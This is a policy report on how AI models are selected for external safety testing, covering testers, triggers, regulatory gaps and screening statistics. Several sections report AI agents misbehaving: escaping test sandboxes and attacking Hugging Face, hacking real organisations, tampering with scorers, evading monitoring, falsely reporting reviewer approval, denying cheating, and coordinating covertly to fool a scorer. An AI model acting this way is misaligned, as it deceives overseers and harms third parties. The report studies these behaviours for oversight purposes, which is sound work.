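The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests unreleased models under a voluntary agreement that governments and leading companies reached at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In 2024 the institute reported "real engagement" from those companies. Its published priorities concern risks more than models. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, it starts from misuse, harm to society and autonomous systems, and promises to focus testing before release on the areas where it adds most value. In a later post, it discusses which systems outsiders should test and when, but offers its ideas as the start of a conversation. An outsider could not use these documents to predict which model the institute will test next.

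The American centre, CAISI, tests American models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor signed the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST also has CAISI coordinate evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, so their concerns probably influence what it examines.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI's first large evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has a stake in such comparisons because its remit includes helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

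CAISI's later results do not read like propaganda, however. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese company's model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. The model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, and it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months before GLM-5.2, in hacking ability.

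CAISI seems to look for the strongest new Chinese model. It evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It later tested DeepSeek V4 in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and described it as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. This looks like an informal trigger that compares each new model with the previous Chinese leader. But CAISI could confirm the ranking only by running the tests, so it must have chosen the models on weaker evidence, such as published benchmark scores and the developer's reputation.

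Testers who download a model's weights don't need the developer's cooperation. They can test for as long as they like, train the model further, and publish their findings without the developer's approval. But those findings usually come too late to affect the release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Companies could still use the report to decide whether to use the model, and defenders could learn from it what attackers now had.

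Kimi K3 was a partial exception in 2026, because the British and American institutes tested it jointly before Moonshot published the weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did much worse than the leading American models at hacking but better than GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. According to TechInformed, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and the institutes called their assessment preliminary.

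### The record, model by model

The table covers a selection of models that developers released, or outsiders tested, in 2025 and 2026. It includes models for which a tester or developer published something about outside testing, plus smaller variants and updates from the same families for contrast. It leaves out families with no such publication, so it makes external testing look more common than it is. Another organisation may have tested a model marked "No METR report".

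| Model | Outside testers | When | Subject of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | METR, Apollo Research | Before release | Automated AI research, uncontrolled self-copying, deception |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | METR | Before release | Automated AI research, uncontrolled self-copying |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | METR | Before release | Automated AI research |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna (OpenAI) | No METR report | | |
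| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Apollo Research | Before release, early version | Deception |
| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 (Anthropic) | METR | Before release | Automated AI research |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | No METR report | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | METR, Frontier Design | Before release | Automated AI research (METR) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Google) | METR | Unclear | Autonomous abilities |
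| Grok 4 (xAI) | METR | Unclear | Autonomous abilities |
| Internal models (Google, Meta), early 2026 | METR | During internal use | Loss of control |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | METR | After release | Autonomous abilities |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | CAISI | After release | General abilities |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | After release | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | CAISI | After release | General abilities, hacking, safeguards |
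| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | UK AISI, CAISI | Before publication of the weights | Hacking |

The entries for Gemini and Grok come from a progress report in which METR (2025) lists both among the models it had evaluated. The information about access to Google's and Meta's internal models comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which describes a study of the most capable internal models at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

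An entry in the table often covers only one kind of risk. METR's tests of the Mythos models concern automated AI research, so they reveal very little about whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. Other outside testers may have examined that risk, but a reader told only that a model had "external testing" could easily assume it was tested for every kind of risk.

### How much do formal triggers explain?

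Neither a compute threshold nor a rule based on the developer's size would have produced this list. DeepSeek-V3 was well below the EU compute threshold, yet METR tested it within two months of its release. Google and Meta are far above every revenue threshold, but there are few published tests of their releases compared with Anthropic's.

Capability explains more of which models get tested. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the strongest models, so a good capability screen would often select them. But it would also select models from Google, which is at the frontier too. OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as having "High" capability in hacking and in biological and chemical risk. A rule based on those ratings would have selected all three, but METR's report covers only Sol.

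Leaving out the two cheaper models was reasonable for METR's purposes. If Sol cannot automate AI research, a weaker model almost certainly can't either. The same reasoning fails for safeguards. OpenAI adapts them to each model's abilities, so a test of Sol's safeguards may not apply to Luna's.

Opus 5 also fits a comparative rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, released in July, rates it no more capable overall than Fable 5, and METR published no report on it. The rule explains the testing of Opus 5.5 less well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts its AI research abilities "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1, which METR had assessed three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) instead emphasizes that the model is the company's first release since it called for a slower pace at the frontier, and the next sentence names METR and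 Frontier Design as outside evaluators. Anthropic had just promised more independent assessment, so releasing its flagship without outside testing would have been embarrassing.

The EU's Code of Practice may have encouraged some of these invitations, because it requires signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions. METR doesn't give that as the reason in its summaries, and the requirement applies equally to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it cannot explain why the first two appear so much more often. The voluntary American framework is secret, so its influence is impossible to judge.

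An existing relationship with an outside tester is the best predictor of a published test before release. Once METR has an agreement with a company and their staff know each other, the next test takes less work to arrange, which probably helps explain why even small updates from Anthropic got one. Companies without such a relationship may never ask for a test. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a variety of outside testers. The index gives xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety overall. None of those three has a published pre-release test in the table, although the grades cover much more than testing.

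Release dates then determine how much work testers have and when. Between 9 June and 23 September 2026, METR reached conclusions on five unreleased models from two companies, an average of one every three weeks. It reached its conclusions on Mythos 5.2 the day after Opus 5.5 launched. A tester choosing models by risk would probably have spread the same effort over more developers and spent longer on each model.

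METR would rather choose by company. It considers periodic reviews of a company's strongest internal models a much more promising way to assess misalignment than testing single models at release. The early 2026 study took that form and included Google and Meta, which rarely appear in METR's reports on individual releases. This approach resembles a developer-based trigger, except that each company had to agree to take part.

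Testers can rely less on invitations by studying models already on sale. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's own evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Anyone who can pay for access can run similar evaluations, but without the unrestricted version and internal information that OpenAI gave METR for Sol.

### What confidentiality hides

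A missing report may mean that nobody outside the company tested the model, or that the testers cannot discuss it. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and shares details only with the researchers directly involved. METR (2026) warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because people could then work out which models they can access. Public lists can also omit published reports. METR's list of evaluation reports leaves out those on Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which it published on the same website.

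Government testers have published less about the models they examined. CAISI's published reports on Chinese models account for only a few of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from many systems. It states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also reports that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, but it doesn't name either model in that finding. The UK government says the institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, so officials may know much that the public cannot check.

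Developers can also influence which results are published. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review of its risk report. That paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was a document review based only on the company's internal text. METR reports that its conclusions did not change as a result of either company's review.

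The terms have since improved a little. For its October study of Anthropic, METR could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing. Under the earlier terms, a developer could have blocked an alarming report, and the public might never have learned of the test. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the published record would look the same if it had. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were using external evaluations, but described the external reviews as "far from independent".

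## Which risks do these rules miss?

Most of the rules described so far apply when a company releases a general-purpose model, and they cover each model on its own. Even with perfectly measured triggers, such rules can miss serious risks from models that companies never release, less capable models that behave badly, specialised models, groups of agents, and developers outside the rules.

### Models that stay inside the company

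Internal deployment can last for months. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Companies may use internal models for legal work, personnel matters or research. Pistillo singles out the use of a model to design and train its successors as potentially concerning.

A trigger based on user numbers will never select a model that stays internal. The EU AI Act may not cover such a model either, because it excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. *Recital 25*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this exclusion to "product-oriented" work, so commercial developers can rely on it too. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's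 *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent entered service by escaping from a test.

His argument is strong for a model that is still being tested, but weaker for one that staff use every day. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. Pistillo also considers whether the Act could apply because the company using the system is in the EU, or because someone uses the system's output there. These arguments concern AI systems, but general-purpose models have separate rules. One recital excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps build next year's commercial model is arguably essential to a product. Pistillo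 regards the whole question as open.

The Act also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. But other AI systems remain covered even when researchers use them, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a company could not exempt an ordinary coding agent just by giving it to its research staff.

The European Commission takes a middle position. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an official told Euronews, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission can act after an escape but cannot use the Act to require outside testing beforehand.

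The Commission may soon test its interpretation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. These requests, the Office's first under its new powers, cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, and that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a strong reason to assess a model's risks before testing it internally, though not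 necessarily to invite external testers.

California deals with internal use more directly, but it requires documents rather than outside tests. Under SB 53, large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Anthropic's policy also calls for a written analysis of a riskier internal model rather than an outside test, and the 30-day deadline starts only when the company itself judges the risk to be significantly greater.

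OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show that unreleased models can harm people outside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly offline environment. In August OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). By then both OpenAI and Anthropic had said that their models hacked real organisations and websites during standard safety testing before release (Axios, 2026, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). These incidents happened in tests rather than everyday use, so they are better evidence of weak containment than of what happens when staff rely on a model. Independent experts advising the Commission worry that companies leave many incidents unreported.

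The strongest models may also stay internal for longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that both have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how the internal models compare with the public ones, though the companies' own disclosures support the claim about containment.

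If companies kept their best models internal, triggers tied to release would select only the weaker ones for testing. Lawmakers could instead tie external testing to events inside the company, such as the first time staff use a model widely or let it act on the company's own systems. They could also require developers above a certain size to accept regular visits from outside testers, whatever they plan to release. METR's study of internal models at four companies in early 2026 shows that such reviews are possible, although each company had agreed to take part.

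External tests of these models need good containment too. One agent faked identities to plant malware during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In a later pre-release study of GPT-6 Astra, AISI had language models simulate the entire scenario, so no action reached a real computer (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Simulation is safer, but a model may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are fake.

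### Models that behave worse than stronger ones

Capability triggers prioritize the most capable models for testing. But harm also depends on a model's propensities, which do not consistently rise or fall with its capabilities.

Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its test contains 25 scenarios. In one described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal give these results, among others:

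| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A tester who could examine only one Google model and chose by capability would pick Gemini 4 Neon over the less advanced Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated almost eight times as often. That difference is far too large to be explained by the margins of error, although they are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the same as Gemini 4 Neon, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

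More capable models can also behave worse. In the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised cyber-attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. To see what the model would try, the institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models in another of the institute's studies cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

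The harm from cheating depends on what a model can do as well as how often it cheats, so a high rate of cheating does not by itself make a model the best choice for a full evaluation. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in the table, yet it can break into a hardened company network without human help. One instance of cheating by that model could do more harm than many by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A sensible rule would therefore treat bad behaviour as an additional reason to test a model, but would not let good behaviour cancel a worrying result on a capability test.

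Short tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a test with 125 runs has an 88% chance of never seeing it:

0.999^125 ≈ 0.88

If a model shows a behavior in about one of every 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would see it about 1,000 times a day.

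Records of real use can supply many more runs. Transluce, a research organisation, examined 8,600 coding-agent sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents severely exaggerated their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. This evidence becomes available only after people start using a model, but companies could collect it during internal deployment and share it with outside testers before release.

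The best available remedy is to screen the behaviour of every significant release, including cheap models, and to give those that do badly a fuller outside test. Gray Swan already runs such a screen without waiting for an invitation. It pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to developers, which gives it some commercial reason to stay on good terms with them.

Publishing the results may also limit the use of the EU exemption for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one. A company cannot use that exemption if it knows of a difference in propensities that could materially increase the risk, and it would be hard to claim not to know once an outside group has published a cheating rate of 62.8%.

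### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. Scientists use them to look for medicines and useful enzymes, but a skilled attacker might use one to make a toxin or virus more dangerous. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Those viruses do not infect people, but the experiment shows why biosecurity specialists pay attention to these models.

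Rules for general-purpose AI can easily miss biological models. The Commission's rule of thumb covers models that produce language, images or video, and a protein sequence is none of these. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP that also have broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The American framework's classified benchmark measures hacking ability. Even the most dangerous biological model could therefore fall outside all three.

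President Biden's 2023 order dealt with this through its lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3, the protein model, took about ten times that amount. So did Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, by an even wider margin. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (4×10^10) × (9.3×10^12) ≈ 2.2×10^24 FLOP

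Crossing the threshold led to reporting rather than an outside test, and no federal rule has replaced it since President Trump revoked the order.

Restoring the 10^23 threshold would cover both models, but it would also apply to small laboratories. At the rental price assumed earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs about $110,000, which many universities could afford. Requiring a full external evaluation of every model above the threshold would burden the groups that compute thresholds usually exempt. A short notification followed by a capability screen would burden them much less.

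Compute thresholds also ignore training data, which matters a great deal for these models. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. Another developer could use the same amount of compute and include them. A better trigger would combine a low compute threshold with a check on whether the training data included dangerous viruses or toxins. If the developer publishes the weights, testers should also check how easily fine-tuning could restore what the developer left out.

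In the EU, the Commission could designate individual biological models as posing systemic risk, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* proposes for ESM3. That would avoid new legislation, but the Commission would have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, and designation would not make external testing mandatory. A separate rule for biological models would be clearer, because it could specify suitable tests and evaluators without stretching a definition written with chatbots in mind.

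External tests cannot remove all of the risk, because many laboratories can build small specialised models. But a design is harmless until someone makes it, and companies that produce DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. These checks provide another chance to stop an attack if testers missed the model.

### Teams of agents

Testers usually examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly run many agents that read and build on each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that a model that behaves well alone can behave badly in such a group.

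Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions banned working around the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models in its family. METR's published report covers only the strongest model in that family, Sol. Of the Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

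Cheating then spread through the record. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the reviewed work still cheated. An honest agent's warning worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

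In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But in separate networks that worked on a different problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

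Every task in the experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the results do not show how often cheating starts in real companies. But OpenAI's agents have cooperated in a similar way. According to Faisal, before the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the agents as communicating and collaborating beforehand.

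None of the main triggers measures the risk from many AI agents working together. Running a thousand copies of a model as a team doesn't change its training compute or its score on a single-agent test, and the whole team may belong to one customer, so a count of users could miss it too. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, argue more generally that legislators did not write the Act with agents in mind. A team may also combine models from several developers, none of which knows how the others' models will affect its own.

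Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of other agents. This need not cost much more than an ordinary test. In many of the experiments, a single live agent read a record that Vaid had prepared in advance, so testers would not need to run hundreds of agents to find out how easily a model copies bad behaviour. Full-scale tests could then concentrate on the models that copy it easily.

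Rules could also require the company that runs the team to get a new assessment, with outside testers for risky uses, before it gives a large group of agents a shared memory or lets them act without human approval. For systems in use, Vaid also suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, letting honest agents warn the others before work is accepted, and making it possible to reverse a mistaken acceptance. Reversal reduced copying only from 96% to 68%, so prevention works much better than correction.

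### Developers outside the rules

Some developers avoid external testing by not joining voluntary arrangements. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the American and British governments also rely on voluntary cooperation for early access to models. A company that doesn't take part can release a model as capable as its competitors' without any outsider examining it first.

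Developers that don't sign the Code are not necessarily the worst behaved. Google signed the whole Code and xAI signed its safety chapter, yet their models had the two highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, worse than most of the leading closed models but better than those two. Regulators should therefore not treat signing the Code as evidence that a company's models are safe, or assume that non-signatories have fewer problems. The UK institute's report on GPT-6 Astra describes recent incidents that prompted its test, including one in which, according to a news report, a Meta model hacked another company during testing.

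The easiest remedy is to test released models without the developer's permission. Gray Swan runs each new release through its benchmarks and has published reports on 78 models. Governments can do the same, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. But these tests usually come after release, and testers may not have access to a version without safeguards unless the developer has published the weights.

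The AI Act binds companies that sell in the EU, wherever their headquarters are, and the Commission can evaluate their models without their consent. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission could make up for the lack of voluntary testing by prioritizing non-signatories' models for evaluation.

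A foreign developer with no European business is harder to regulate. If it publishes the weights, people in Europe can still download them, and regulators may be unable to collect a fine. But most businesses will use such a model through a cloud company, which is easier to regulate. Regulators could require the cloud company to obtain an outside test before offering a highly capable model to customers. Governments could also refuse to buy products that depend on untested models. Neither measure would affect an attacker who runs a private copy.

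The hardest case is a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself in a country that does not require testing. It has no users to count and no released model for others to examine. Chip sales records, whistleblower reports and intelligence work might reveal that the model exists, but testing it would still require the developer's consent or an agreement with the government with authority over the developer.

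## How can the triggers be combined when testers are few?

Each trigger misses some models that need testing. A compute threshold misses small biological models that a test of biology skills could catch, and a hacking test misses a model that cheats constantly but is poor at hacking. Combining triggers can reduce the number missed, but it can also give testers more models that don't need testing. The balance between these effects depends on how the rule combines the triggers and how often they misclassify the same models.

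### Either screen or both

As a hypothetical example, suppose developers release 40 models a year, four of which warrant external testing. Testers have two screens, each of which catches 80% of the models that warrant testing and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The screens are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely.

With one screen, the results for an average year are:

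Selected: (4 × 0.8) + (36 × 0.1) = 6.8

Missed: 4 × 0.2 = 0.8

Testers could instead examine every model that either screen flags. They would then miss a model only if both screens missed it, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But 19% of the other models would have at least one false flag:

Selected: (4 × 0.96) + (36 × 0.19) = 10.7

Missed: 4 × 0.04 = 0.16

A stricter rule would require flags from both screens. That happens for 64% of the models that warrant testing and 1% of the others:

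Selected: (4 × 0.64) + (36 × 0.01) = 2.9

Missed: 4 × 0.36 = 1.44

| Rule | Models selected | Unnecessary tests | Missed models | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 6.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Either screen flags | 10.7 | 6.8 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| Both screens flag | 2.9 | 0.4 | 1.44 | 1.0 |

The last column assumes that testers examine each selected model for four kinds of risk and that a team completes 12 evaluations a year.

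Under the "either" rule, the second screen adds 3.9 tests a year and catches 0.64 more models. That is about six tests for each extra model caught, compared with about two for the first screen. Running six tests to find a model that could help with a serious attack is still reasonable if testers have the time.

If there are only enough testers for the one-screen rule, testers would have to cut each evaluation from 20 business days to about 13 under the "either" rule. The "either" rule would still find more dangerous models overall if the shorter evaluations were more than 83% as likely to find a danger as the full ones (3.2 ÷ 3.84). That is plausible for automated tests but doubtful for risks that require long elicitation.

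### When screens make the same mistakes

Real screens are seldom independent. Two capability tests may both miss a model that deliberately does badly when tested, or one that needs better prompting. Suppose that when one screen misses a model, the other also misses it 60% of the time, instead of the 20% expected if they were independent. Suppose also that when one wrongly flags a model, the other also wrongly flags it 55% of the time instead of 10%. The 60% and 55% figures each correspond to a correlation of 0.5.

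| Rule | Selected, independent screens | Missed, independent screens | Selected, correlated screens | Missed, correlated screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either screen flags | 10.7 | 0.16 | 8.7 | 0.48 |
| Both screens flag | 2.9 | 1.44 | 4.9 | 1.12 |

Under the "either" rule, the second screen now prevents 0.32 misses a year, half as many as before. It also adds half as many tests, so catching each extra model still takes about six tests. With perfect correlation, the second screen would add nothing.

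The worst combination is a pair of screens that miss the same models but raise different false alarms. For example, two hacking benchmarks might both miss the same models because they use weak prompting, while leaked answers inflate different models' scores on each. The second benchmark would then require about 11 tests for each extra model caught.

It makes sense to combine triggers that fail for different reasons. A distilled model can fall below a compute threshold but score high on a capability test, while a model that hides its abilities during a test can still exceed the compute threshold. For the same reason, adding a third hacking benchmark would probably help less than adding a first screen for bad behaviour.

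### Combinations in law and in published proposals

Illinois requires a yearly compliance audit of companies that meet two conditions. The first, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is training a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later material modifications. The second is more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold that MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes as deliberately narrow. The revenue condition limits costs for small companies but does not identify dangerous models.

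The EU's rules are closer to an "either" rule, because a model can enter the systemic-risk class through its compute or through a decision by the European Commission. However, the Commission can only choose models that its officials have noticed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a broader "either" rule. It defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks, but acknowledges that this would leave out specialised systems with dangerous abilities. A rule could therefore have "multiple sufficient thresholds", one for general ability and others for particular risks.

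The same report suggests that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant quick exemptions. In the example, if they removed half of the unnecessary selections under the "either" rule, testers would have about seven models to examine, nearly the same as with one screen. If they also wrongly exempted a tenth of the flagged models that warranted testing, the rule would still miss fewer such models than one screen would, 0.54 a year instead of 0.8.

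### Several depths of testing

A rule can also set how deeply testers examine each model. In the example with independent screens, the number of flags is a good guide:

| Flags | Models | Models that warrant testing | Share that warrant testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.9 | 2.56 | 88% |
| One | 7.8 | 1.28 | 16% |
| None | 29.3 | 0.16 | 0.5% |

Testers could give every model with two flags a full 20-day evaluation and every model with one flag a five-day evaluation. Suppose that, after the shorter evaluation, 75% of the models that warrant testing and 20% of the others go on to a full one. For each kind of risk, this would take about 142 working days a year, compared with 136 if testers used one screen and fully evaluated every model it flagged. The number of missed models would fall from 0.8 to 0.48.

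*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four depths, called AI Assurance Levels. They cover the company's practices as well as its models:

- Level 1 takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors mostly have black-box access and rely heavily on the company's own statements.
- Level 2 takes at least several months. Auditors repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one on sale.
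- Level 3 lasts for years and gives auditors full access to models, training data and decisions.
- Level 4 adds unannounced inspections and technical checks that could expose deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources.

According to the report, published in January 2026, only the first two levels were feasible at the time. It recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That group could include, for example, any company that in the previous year had produced a system within three months of the best at the time. If the best score on Epoch AI's index rises 14 points a year, three months is equivalent to about 3.5 points.

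The report estimates, with great uncertainty, that testing costs $300,000 to $600,000 per model at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. At level 1 prices, examining the 11 models selected by the "either" rule would cost $3 million to $6 million. That is less than the US testing centre's annual budget, so the shortage of qualified people is probably a tighter limit than money. The report estimates that specialist testing organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI.

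When tests vary in depth, people can more easily mistake a light one for a thorough one. Level 1 testing can find dangers that appear under standard methods, but not abilities that require skilled elicitation or problems that a company conceals. A company that advertises external testing should therefore state how deep the testing was.

### Families, fixed intervals and incidents

Developers often release a family of models in different sizes together. If the 11 selected models came from seven families, testing only the most capable model in each would save four full evaluations. METR took this shortcut with GPT-5.6. It suits tests of ability but not tests of safeguards or behaviour. Testers should take extra care with the strongest model, because underestimating it could lead them to wrongly clear the whole family.

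*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends basing the interval between scheduled retests on how quickly the thing being tested changes. Auditors would review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine major training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor a model's everyday behaviour continuously. Each finding would include the conditions under which it remains valid and would lapse when they no longer hold.

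A schedule makes reviews easy to plan, but a company could release a major change just after one. Event triggers help close that gap. A serious incident is an especially useful trigger because it can expose a danger that every earlier test missed. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Signatories of the EU's Code have two to 15 days, depending on severity.

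If every report led to an outside test, a company would have a reason to classify an incident as minor. Regulators could reduce this problem by also accepting reports from users, researchers and employees.

### Random checks of models that no screen flagged

Testers could also examine a few unselected models at random. In the example, one screen leaves 33.2 models unselected, and 0.8 of them warrant testing. Three random checks a year would therefore find a missed model about 7% of the time:

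3 × 0.8 ÷ 33.2 ≈ 0.07

This is little to gain from three full evaluations. Random checks are mainly meant to estimate how many models the screen misses, and even that takes a long time. After ten years and 30 checks, testers would have only a 52% chance of having found even one missed model. If they had found none, the screen could still be missing as many as about three models a year, at the 95% confidence level. With a programme this small, testers can detect a very bad screen but can't tell a good one from a mediocre one.

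Testers in different countries could get an answer sooner by pooling their results. Ten countries making three checks a year each would have 30 after one year, but they would have to use the same screen and similar standards. They could also check more of the models that scored just below the line, as long as they adjusted the estimate to account for this. The checks need better elicitation than the original screen, or they may produce the same errors.

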